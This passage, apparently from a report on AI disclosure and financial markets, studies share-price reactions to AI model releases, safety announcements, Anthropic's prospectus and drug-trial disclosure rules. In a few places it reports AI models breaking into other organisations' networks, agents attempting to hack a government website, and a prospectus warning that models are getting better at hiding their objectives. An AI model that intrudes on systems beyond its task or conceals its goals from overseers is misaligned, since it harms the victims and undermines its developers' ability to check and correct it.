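DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Outside estimates for other leading models ran from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported most of the savings itself, and analysts later doubted some of its claims. But if developers could build such a model for so little, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

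Moonshot made no such claim about K3. It charged $15 for a million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used more tokens to reach an answer. As a result, a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less to run on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the models that Taboga compared. Investors learned mainly that there was one more credible supplier at roughly the existing price.

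Taboga calls the returns descriptive. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for the overall market. He took the windows from market commentary, so the dates depend partly on the reaction he wanted to measure. Both windows were in an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Such news can hide the effect of the releases as well as add to it, so he does not treat the price falls as upper limits on that effect.

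Some of the falls are too large to be ordinary noise. Nvidia fell 17.0 percent in a single trading day. If Zhipu's shares normally moved by 6 percent a day (an assumed figure, high even for a new listing), its two-day fall of 35.1 percent would be about four standard deviations. On the same assumption, MiniMax's fall of 17.1 percent would be about two. The Zhipu and MiniMax falls may also have a cause that Taboga does not list. Large investors in Hong Kong offerings commonly agree not to sell for six months, and both companies listed in January 2026, so some of those agreements could have expired in July.

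### Contagion or competition

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had publicly traded shares, so researchers can't use the disclosing company's stock return to separate the two effects. They have to rely on evidence from rivals alone.

Competition seems to explain how share prices reacted to K3. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose products were closest to Moonshot's, lost most. Before K3's release, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model that could take in images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but their shares barely fell or even rose. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, which can still make money from AI when models become cheaper.

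Part of the difference may reflect the companies' size, but some large companies also fell. In July 2026, Alphabet lost 5.0 points more than the S&P 500 and Meta lost 3.7 points more. These losses are consistent with a competition effect on US developers, though company earnings might also explain them. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges while both companies were private, fell by 1.8 and 5.0 percent, but few people trade those contracts, so their prices are a poor guide.

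The reaction to R1 is harder to classify. Nvidia lost value because investors expected AI developers to buy less from it. This is neither a contagion effect nor a competition effect as this report uses the terms, because Nvidia supplies developers and does not compete with them. Among the developers, Meta and Alibaba rose, perhaps because cheaper training helps companies that spend heavily on it, while Alphabet and Microsoft fell.

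Taboga's comparison is also limited by which companies were publicly traded. The two companies that lost the most in July 2026 were not yet listed in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which R1 threatened most directly, were private. R1 may have done as much damage to small developers as K3 did without it showing up in share prices.

A price reaction also reflects what investors believe that day, which may be wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models seem to have led people to use AI more, so demand for chips did not fall.

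### Cost, capability and the number of suppliers

News about cost moved prices most, but with a delay. DeepSeek published its $5.6 million cost figure in late December 2024, in a technical report on the model underlying R1. Nvidia's shares fell a month later, after people had started using R1 and analysts had written about it. A study of price changes around the report's date would have missed this drop. Prices might take just as long to respond to an important number that an analyst finds deep in a safety framework.

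The AI laws do not require developers to publish what a model cost to train. Listed developers report their total spending, which does not show what any one model cost. The main duties might not apply to a model like R1, because a developer that found a way to train with less computing could stay below the laws' computing thresholds.

News about capability moved prices in several of these studies, though less sharply. Bond yields responded to releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner, and share prices responded more to frontier releases than to others. The laws require some relevant disclosure, since large developers must summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, and a model that can break into computer networks is probably also good at writing software. But the maintenance companies lost value on news about a particular paid job, and no law requires developers to report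 how well their models do paid work.

The only news that a required disclosure could give investors before a product launches is that another supplier is coming. If the European Commission added a model to its public list before the launch, investors in companies like Zhipu would learn of a new competitor. They would not learn the model's price or quality, and the Commission could delay the entry to protect trade secrets. New York's list of large developers will also name companies, but Moonshot would have been too small to appear on it. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, a month before K3 came out.

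## How markets have reacted to AI safety news, regulation and securities filings

The launch of a better model is usually good news for its developer. Safety news is more ambiguous, because evidence that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is capable. In 2026 several developers announced that their models had broken into other companies' networks. Investors also reacted to calls for slower development. From October they could read the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares.

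### Safety news in 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six safety incidents and decisions between July 21 and September 28. The table below includes five of them, two August publications about OpenAI's models, and two announcements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. A dash means the table doesn't report a price change for that date.

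| Date | News | Could investors trade the discloser's shares? | Raw change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its AI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company | No | — |
| July 30 | Anthropic announces that its models hacked three organizations | No | — |
| August 5 | Meta announces that its Muse model hacked another company during a security test | Yes | — |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out critical cyber capability in its next model | No | — |
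| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the Hugging Face attack | No | — |
| September 12 (Saturday) | Amodei calls for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive agrees | No | S&P 500 −0.48%, a chip fund −5.3% (September 14) |
| September 18 | Google reports that Gemini hacked three companies in May | Yes | — |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, after pausing training of its latest models | No | — |
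| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Yes | Anthropic +15.9% |

In six of the nine cases investors could not trade the discloser's shares. An event study of the two incidents at listed companies, Meta and Google, would probably miss any effect because the companies are so large. If Alphabet, Google's owner, is worth $4 trillion and has a residual volatility of 1.5 percent a day (both figures are assumed), the smallest one-day effect a study could reliably detect is 4.2 percent, or about $170 billion. In one of Google's three cases the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found passwords and credentials in a public repository. Investors are unlikely to value the consequences at anything near that amount, so a flat share price on September 18 would not show that they were indifferent to such breaches.

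The dates are also uncertain. Google disclosed its breaches four months after they happened, and only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility. By the time the investigators reported on August 26, investors had known about the attack for more than a month, so only the new details could surprise them. The developer involved can also be unclear. On the day OpenAI shelved its model, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

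### The sell-off of September 14

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed. AI-linked shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday.

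These are the raw changes at the US close, from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*:

| Index, sector or fund | Change |
|---|---|
| iShares Semiconductor fund | −5.3% |
| VanEck Semiconductor fund | −4.4% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 industrial sector | −1.44% |
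| Nasdaq 100 | −0.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.29% |
| S&P 500 health sector | +1.35% |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.79% |

Many headlines that day reported larger losses from early trading. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*, a Reuters story, reported the Nasdaq 100 down 1.7 percent, about twice its fall at the close. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) attributes part of the recovery to a slight fall in oil prices during the day.

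The chip funds' fall was large, but how unusual it was depends on their normal volatility. If the iShares fund usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500 and has a residual volatility of 1.5 percent a day (both figures are assumed), the market model predicts a fall of about 1.0 percent. The abnormal return is then −4.3 percent, with a t-value of −2.9. If the residual volatility were 2.5 percent, the t-value would be −1.7, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The S&P 500 is also a flawed benchmark here because it contains the large US chipmakers.

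Two events earlier in the month are unlikely to explain Monday's fall alone, because chip shares rose on Friday, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 10 Anthropic had published a report on people who used its Claude models for cyber operations, fraud and weapons development.

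Altman's other statement that weekend is a more likely cause of the falls. He announced that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, citing safety. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that owns part of OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 percent during Monday's trading, while the chipmaker TSMC fell 1.2 percent. This suggests the delayed listing mattered to OpenAI's investors. The delay can't explain the falls in companies that don't own OpenAI shares, unless investors thought OpenAI would have less money to spend on computing. Because the essay and the interview appeared on the same day, no event study of daily prices can separate their effects.

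Other bad economic news probably explains some of the fall in the broad indexes. The Business Times' *US stocks* reports that the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023. Brent crude oil settled at $105.68 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at about 90 percent. This news does less to explain why chipmakers fell while software companies such as Adobe and Workday rose, since higher interest rates should hurt both.

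### Slower spending or greater danger

Shares fell most at companies that sell equipment to AI developers and data centers. In early trading, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make machines for chip factories, fell 8 percent and 7 percent, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.6 percent. If developers slow down, they will buy fewer chips and less electricity, and these suppliers will lose sales whether or not AI is dangerous. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told Reuters that the leases, debts and power commitments would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly.

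Other price changes fit the same explanation. Software shares had been falling because investors feared competition from AI companies, so slower AI progress was good news for software companies. Alphabet and Meta make up most of the value of the communication services sector, so at least one of them very probably rose. Both spend heavily on AI, and a general slowdown would let them spend less without falling behind. Investors who had mainly become more worried about catastrophe would have had little reason to buy either stock.

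Shares of cybersecurity companies rose, which is some evidence that investors also thought about danger. But investors would have no use for profits from predicting a catastrophe that destroyed companies in general. Share prices therefore can't show whether investors dismissed Amodei's most extreme warnings or believed them and saw no way to profit.

Investors also had to judge whether a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank thought it unlikely, given the competition between companies and countries. The investor Michael Burry called the warnings "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". If he was right, the bad news was about demand. If a real slowdown would cut chipmakers' value by 30 percent (an invented figure), a 5 percent fall means that investors raised its probability by about 17 percentage points.

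The sell-off shows that executives' statements about safety can coincide with large price changes when those statements also concern spending. It is weaker evidence of how investors react to required disclosures, because they don't normally learn from a safety framework or test summary that a whole industry might buy fewer chips.

### Price reactions to regulation

Regulation can change share prices before any company has disclosed anything. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund, found that companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff had higher returns around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. The study attributes the gain to "jurisdictional capital", the experience with European regulators that makes new rules easier to follow. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI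 and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it.

This is a comparison between companies, so it doesn't show whether the proposal raised or lowered share prices overall. It also measures the effect of a rule rather than the effect of the information companies later publish under it. The 2021 proposal didn't yet contain the duties for general-purpose models. The result does suggest a competition effect, since companies that found the rules easier to follow could take business from others. Companies with a strong EU presence and expanding AI work later earned a larger share of their revenue from the EU when their competitors were less established there.

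Investors, however, reacted negatively to a European disclosure rule outside AI, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on environmental and social matters. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* finds that US companies exposed to the directive had significantly negative abnormal returns around the main events that led to its passage. The study attributes the losses mainly to investors demanding higher returns for holding the shares, which lowers the share price.

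That explanation is plausible for AI too, because investors dislike uncertainty about rules. Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) measures companies' exposure to AI from the transcripts of their calls with analysts. Shen argues that the opportunities from AI make companies resemble growth companies, which tend to have lower expected returns, while uncertainty about regulation raises expected returns.

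Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors earn a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen took 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used a statistical method to group them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to seven kinds of risk in a list from MIT. Four kinds had enough matching news for a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure.

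Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to differences in share returns. Shares that responded most strongly to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than those that responded least, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. But the measure peaked mostly on days of AI policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the measure as tracking how clear AI policy is, and thinks investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear.

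Shen arrived at that interpretation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Using four measures also raised the chance that one would look significant by luck, although the estimate was positive and significant in all 30 versions of the main test. The category that covers failures of AI systems produced no measure. The sample ends in December 2025, before the incidents in the table above, so the study doesn't show how investors price such failures now.

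### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first publish a registration statement, known as an S-1, which contains its prospectus. It can first have the regulator review a confidential draft. On June 1 Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, but the notice gave no financial or technical information and no share price. Investors could not read the document until October 26.

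Anthropic's IPO prospectus had 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could damage later models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because they have become better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

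These passages are closer to AI safety disclosure than anything in an ordinary prospectus, but they may have contained little that was new. Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Companies also have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, and Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that long risk sections are common. The warnings that CBS News and Nolan quote contain no test scores or probabilities, so investors could not use them to compare Anthropic with other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thought that Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company.

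Rivals could learn more from the financial sections. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 listed about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion of the total due within a year. The total was about $901 billion in the November 10 version, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German investor site finanzen.net. A competitor can use such figures to estimate how much computing Anthropic expects to have, which California's safety law does not require any developer to publish.

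The November amendment also reported third-quarter results. Revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to $16.96 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing that it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts. Rivals and investors therefore learned that the company had been short of computing capacity during the summer.

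Bloomberg had already reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, about 1 percent below the official figure. It had also reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which leaves out some costs, so the operating loss may have surprised investors more than the revenue did.

### A company without a share price

Anthropic published its prospectus more than three weeks before its shares began trading on an exchange, so researchers cannot run an ordinary event study of it, though they could look for a substitute.

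- **Prediction markets.** People can bet on a company's valuation before it lists. Mowshowitz reports that these markets implied a fall of about 4 percent in Anthropic's value when the third-quarter revenue became known. He thought the fall was small because investors already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to rivals.
- **Pre-listing trading.** Besides the little-used cryptocurrency futures, informal trading just before the first official trade suggested an opening price of $100 to $107. The shares opened at $111.50.
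- **Owners' shares.** Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google about $10 billion, or 0.25 percent of a company worth $4 trillion, which is too little to detect.
- **The offer price.** Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 on November 10 and a final price of $83 on November 18. The company and its banks choose these prices after asking large investors what they would pay, so they react to news slowly and only a few times.

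The offer price also may not show how the prospectus affected Anthropic's value. At $83, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' options, a quarter less than the $2 trillion people had discussed in early October. A later and much larger sell-off could account for the whole difference. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost $8.7 trillion between October 6 and November 20, according to *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026).

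### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17 percent above the $83 offer price, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 2 percent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The 17 percent gain is not an ordinary return because the offer price was never a market price. Investors who bought at the first trade had lost 12.9 percent by the close. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and then recovered, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

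On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to an incident. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day to close at $106.45, a raw return of 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This was the first time investors could trade a leading independent AI developer's shares on the day it announced a safety delay.

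The rise is far too large to be a direct valuation of the delay. Six weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion, while the rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. Losing all six weeks of revenue would cost only about 0.6 percent of the company's value before the announcement. A delay could cost more if customers left permanently, and Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but such losses would lower the price.

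Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of strength, the interpretation in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. They may also have concluded that the next model would be unusually capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over the preceding weekend people in the industry had circulated rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. That Monday the company published research in which AI made progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption. Amodei also proposed new laws, which might restrict Anthropic's rivals as well.

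Some of the buying probably had nothing to do with safety. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which leads index funds to buy the shares, and an analyst at GF Securities predicted strong revenue growth. The investment bank Baird began covering the company with a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The shares were up only about 7 percent when the market opened, so more than half of the day's gain came later, after investors had had time to read Amodei's headline announcement. A researcher with minute-by-minute prices could check whether that later rise followed the encryption research, an analyst's note or end-of-day purchases by index funds.

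Daily prices can't show whether Anthropic's rise on November 30 was unusual, because there were only five earlier ordinary daily returns to compare it with. Even if it was the largest of the six, that day's return would rank first by chance one time in six, far above the usual 5 percent threshold.

Four days later, on December 4, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, and most AI shares fell. Anthropic's dropped from $121.04 to as low as $111.52, then recovered to close at $126.00, up 4.1 percent, so a study of closing prices would miss the initial drop. That drop looks like contagion, because weak sales at OpenAI might mean weak demand for AI. The recovery looks like a competition effect, with investors deciding that OpenAI's lost customers had gone to Anthropic.

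By that date Anthropic had not yet published a quarterly report as a listed company, so its share price had never reacted to a scheduled disclosure of its own. Other events could also affect the price before the first report. Existing shareholders may sell up to 303 million shares from December 15, and Nasdaq may add the company to the Nasdaq 100 later that month.

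## What drug companies did when trial results had to be published

The drug industry has the best records of how rivals actually use published information in their research decisions, whereas share prices show only what investors expect rivals to do. Since 2007, US law has required companies to publish information about clinical trials, which test medicines on people. Trials are expensive and most new drugs fail them, so a competitor can learn a lot from the results without paying for the trials.

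Mandatory publication of drug trial results is the closest tested case to the AI disclosure laws for studying how rivals react. A drug company can learn from a competitor's failed trial that its own research is likely to fail. The Toxics Release Inventory had a purpose more similar to that of the AI laws, but companies can learn little about making a better product from a competitor's factory emissions.

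Drug companies seem to have responded in three ways. Some quit projects after a similar project failed. Some slowed down, apparently to wait for results that rivals would soon have to publish. Others started more trials of existing drugs, a cheaper way to build on what others had learned.

### What the two rules required

Companies test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2, in up to several hundred patients, is the first real test of whether the drug works. Phase 3 is meant to confirm the result in as many as 3,000 patients. About a quarter to a third of the drugs that enter Phase 2 do well enough to move on, according to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues.

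Before 2007, competitors usually knew that a trial existed but not how it worked or what it found. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) required companies to register nearly all trials from Phase 2 onward on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They also had to file summary results within a year of the trial's end, though they could extend this in some cases. The penalties included fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal research grants.

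The law had a large gap because companies did not have to publish results for drugs that regulators never approved, and drugs that fail their trials rarely win approval. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect on January 18, 2017, closed the gap by requiring results from every covered trial, whether or not regulators approved the drug. It also required more detail, including how and when the company measured each outcome, who the patients were, how many died, and the full trial plan.

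Enforcement was weak under both rules. UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a campaign group's report, estimates that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has failed to collect $62 billion in fines and that almost 5,000 trials are missing from the database. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to companies and researchers after finding that nearly 30 percent of the studies likely to be covered had filed no results, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The studies below therefore measure what happened when disclosure increased but remained incomplete.

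### Quitting after a rival's failure

A rival's failure has the same two opposing effects on a research project as on a share price. The project becomes more valuable because it has one fewer competitor, but the failure may also show that the idea behind both projects is wrong.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated the two effects by sorting rivals into groups. Some were treating the same disease, some were using the same biological mechanism (blocking the same protein, for example), and some were doing both. He followed 10,639 Phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, counting each use of a drug for one disease as a project. He then measured how much more often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure:

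| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate of quitting |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | More than doubled |
| Mechanism only | Up about 18% |
| Disease only | No clear change |

In an average quarter, companies dropped 1.2 percent of the projects still running. That rate doubled to roughly 2.5 percent after a company's closest rival had failed, so most companies still carried on.

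In the spring of 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a skin cancer trial of its own IDO drug, citing the failure of a competitor's trial. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of an IDO drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion purchase.

Krieger found no unusual rise in companies quitting trials in the three quarters before a rival announced a failure. There should have been one if companies were quitting around the same time because they shared a bad idea and discovered the problem separately. He estimates that learning from competitors' failures moved more than $2 billion of research spending away from Phase 2 trials that would otherwise have continued.

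These reactions did not depend on a disclosure law. Companies mostly revealed the failures in press releases, lists of current projects and financial filings, often with little detail.

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, tested whether FDAAA made companies suspend projects more often. They followed 6,537 projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced it or if no news of the project had appeared for four or five years, because companies may drop failed projects without announcing it. About 11 percent of projects were suspended in a given year. After allowing for differences between companies, diseases and projects, the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after the law.

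The 2008 financial crisis began soon after the law passed and could have had the same effect. Hsu and colleagues therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in a group that the law affected strongly with the change in one it affected weakly. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a shortage of credit, cancels out.

The researchers grouped the projects by disease. The law revealed more about diseases where companies ran nearly all of the trials. Rivals could already read a lot about diseases where universities and hospitals ran many of them, because academics want to publish and leading medical journals had decided in 2004 to accept only registered trials. The suspension rate rose by about 1.4 points more in a disease where companies ran every trial than in one where they ran half. Where companies' share of the trials was 20 points higher, the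 number of new Phase 2 and Phase 3 projects fell by an extra 6.5 percent.

This estimate is more believable than the 4.7-point estimate, but the method removes any effect the law had equally on all diseases. It also relies heavily on a few diseases, because companies ran more than half of the projects for 470 of the 547 diseases. Suspensions were already rising between 2004 and 2006, and Hsu and colleagues checked that their result would hold if a moderate trend of that kind had continued.

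The study's best evidence that companies were learning is which ones suspended projects and when. Before 2007, a company was less likely to suspend a project after several rivals had suspended theirs for the same disease, as if it saw an opportunity. After 2007 it was more likely to do so, as if it saw a warning. The change was concentrated in companies that had recently moved few drugs forward, which had the least information of their own. Across all the companies in the study, suspensions by rivals with a strong record made others more likely to suspend projects, while suspensions by weak rivals had no clear effect. Companies short of money also reacted more strongly.

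Hsu and colleagues' explanation treats FDAAA as a law that revealed failures, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies did not have to publish results for unapproved drugs until 2017. If so, the law did not require results for most of the failures in the 2002 to 2012 data. It did make the designs of those trials public, so a rival could see what a company had tried and then learn from a press release that it had stopped. The law also covered failed attempts to use an approved drug for another disease. Either could explain some of what rivals learned, but the study can't show how much came from the published results.

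Abandoning a drug can be good for everyone if it would have failed anyway. Drugs that companies began developing after the law had about 49 percent fewer reports of serious side effects per year than earlier drugs, adjusted for time on the market. But the data stop in 2017, so the newer group includes only drugs that went from first trial to approval in under ten years, and those may have been safer anyway.

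Hsu and colleagues also looked for harm to patients. They divided the leading causes of illness and early death into the diseases where growth in the number of active projects slowed most and the rest. Between 2000 and 2016, the years of healthy life lost rose 4.21 percent in the first group and fell 8.27 percent in the second. This is weak evidence that the law harmed patients. Approved drugs took about five years on average to get from their first Phase 1 trial to approval, so projects that companies abandoned after 2007 could have helped patients only near the end of the period.

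### Waiting for a rival's result

A company that expects a rival to publish a useful result may prefer to wait for it. In an invented example, a trial costs $50 million, has a 40 percent chance of success and would bring in $200 million if it succeeded. Starting now is worth 0.4 × $200 million − $50 million = $30 million on average.

Suppose also that a rival is already testing a drug so similar that both will work or neither will, and that the two drugs won't compete for patients. If the company waits for the rival's result, it spends the $50 million only if the drug works, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 150 = $60 million before counting the patent time lost. If the delay reduces the value by a quarter, waiting is worth $45 million when the rival is certain to publish and $22.5 million when it never does. The company should therefore wait if the chance of publication is more than one in three.

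If both companies reason this way, neither wants to run the first trial. Cunningham and colleagues show in a model of two companies that each is less likely to start early when results are more likely to be published. This happens even if a company learns nothing about the science from its rival's result, because it still learns whether the rival has already won the market. In their model, publishing everything is not always best for society, since patients may wait longer for a good drug.

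Krieger assumed that companies would not wait, because waiting would waste time under patent. His data end in 2014, before the Final Rule. Cunningham and colleagues studied the period after it, when companies could expect many more results to be published.

Companies published more of their trial results after the rule took effect. The share of completed Phase 2 company trials with public results within 24 months rose from 68 percent in 2010–2016 to 78 percent in 2017–2019. For unsuccessful trials, including inconclusive ones and those that ended early, it rose from 60 to 75 percent, and for successful trials from 85 to 92 percent. Results appeared at about the same speed as before until the one-year deadline, when many were published at once. This timing is good evidence that the rule caused the increase.

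Development then slowed in several ways:

- The median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days if it started after the rule and about 700 if it started before.
- Companies used to follow almost 70 percent of Phase 1 trials with another trial of the same drug within a year. Afterward they did so for less than 50 percent.
- Two years into a Phase 2 cancer trial, companies were running fewer than four sites on average, compared with about eight before. A site is a hospital or clinic that recruits and treats patients, so fewer sites usually means slower and cheaper progress.

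The most direct evidence that companies waited for results from trials of related drugs comes from cancer research. For each cancer trial, Cunningham and colleagues counted the trials of related drugs that had finished but not yet reported. After 2017, companies finished their own trials more slowly and ran fewer sites when that number was high. Before 2017, the number made no clear difference. After the researchers accounted for this pattern, completion rates did not differ significantly between trials that began before the rule and those that began after it.

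The share of trials reported within two years rose from around 20 to around 60 percent at universities and other non-commercial sponsors, a much larger change than at companies, but the non-commercial trials slowed little or not at all. The extra paperwork therefore probably did not cause the slowdown at companies. Non-commercial sponsors have less to gain than companies do from watching competitors.

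The slowdown may have other causes. The one-year deadline for publishing results starts when a trial ends, so a company could keep a trial open to withhold its own results rather than to wait for information. Trial guidelines also changed in 2017 and 2018, although Cunningham and colleagues think the changes were too minor to matter. The pandemic disrupted many trials, but the researchers still found the slowdown when they excluded everything after March 2020.

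The slowdown also began slightly early, among trials that started in 2015 and 2016, so something other than the rule may have been involved. The rule could still explain the timing, because regulators announced it in 2014 and it covered any trial that finished after it took effect. A company starting a two-year trial in 2015 therefore already had reason to consider it.

### Copying, and why the number of trials could rise

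In *Learning from Failure*, Wang studied the same extension of the reporting rules to unapproved drugs and found that companies started more trials. The increase was lasting and became visible a year after the change, which fits the one-year deadline for reporting a finished trial. Most of the extra trials tested existing drugs rather than novel ones, which Wang interprets as a "fast-follow" strategy. A company that can see where others went wrong may find it safer to run another trial on a known drug than to develop a new one.

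This result and the fall in new projects after FDAAA can both be true, for three reasons. First, FDAAA mainly made companies publish trial designs and the results of approved drugs, while the Final Rule added the results of drugs that had failed. Second, Hsu and colleagues' data end in 2012, several years before the Final Rule. Third, they counted projects to develop new drugs, while Wang counted trials. Several trials of one drug for one disease count as one project, so a company that gives up a plan for a new drug but runs more trials of another starts fewer projects and more trials.

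Wang's result is harder to reconcile with the slowdown that Cunningham and colleagues found, because both studied the same rule. Cunningham and colleagues measured how fast each trial ran and how soon another followed Phase 1, not how many trials companies started in total. Companies could have started more trials while running each one more slowly and at fewer sites. This would suit a company that wanted to keep several options open until its rivals reported results, but nobody has shown that the same companies did both.

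### When companies quit, wait or copy

A company's response depends partly on whether the news is about a drug's science or its market. Cunningham and colleagues compared rivals' published Phase 2 results with the trials that a company started afterward. When a rival's drug used the same mechanism as the company's, success led the company to start more trials and failure led it to start fewer. The pattern reversed when the rival's drug treated the same type of disease. The measured effects are as large as the average monthly chance that a company starts a Phase 2 trial (about 1 percent), so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

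Companies are most likely to drop a drug after a rival's drug with the same mechanism fails, particularly when they have little evidence of their own. Krieger found that companies reacted less to rivals' failures when their own drug was in the final phase of trials, because by then they knew more about it than they could learn from a competitor's result. If few companies are competing to treat a disease, the failure of a drug with a different mechanism makes the others less likely to quit, since each can expect a larger share of the market.

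A company has reason to wait only if a rival with a closely related project is likely to publish its results soon and the delay would not do the company too much harm. Weak enforcement therefore reduces waiting as well as learning from rivals' results. Kao (2022) found that companies in more competitive markets report results less often and later, so the results most worth waiting for may be the least likely to arrive on time.

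Companies can copy a rival's idea if they have the right to use it and the trial results are good, or are bad but show how to do better. US regulators usually give the maker of a newly approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights. Hsu and colleagues found no reaction when rivals' projects succeeded, and they suggest two reasons: these exclusive rights and the rarity of successes.

### How far AI resembles drug development

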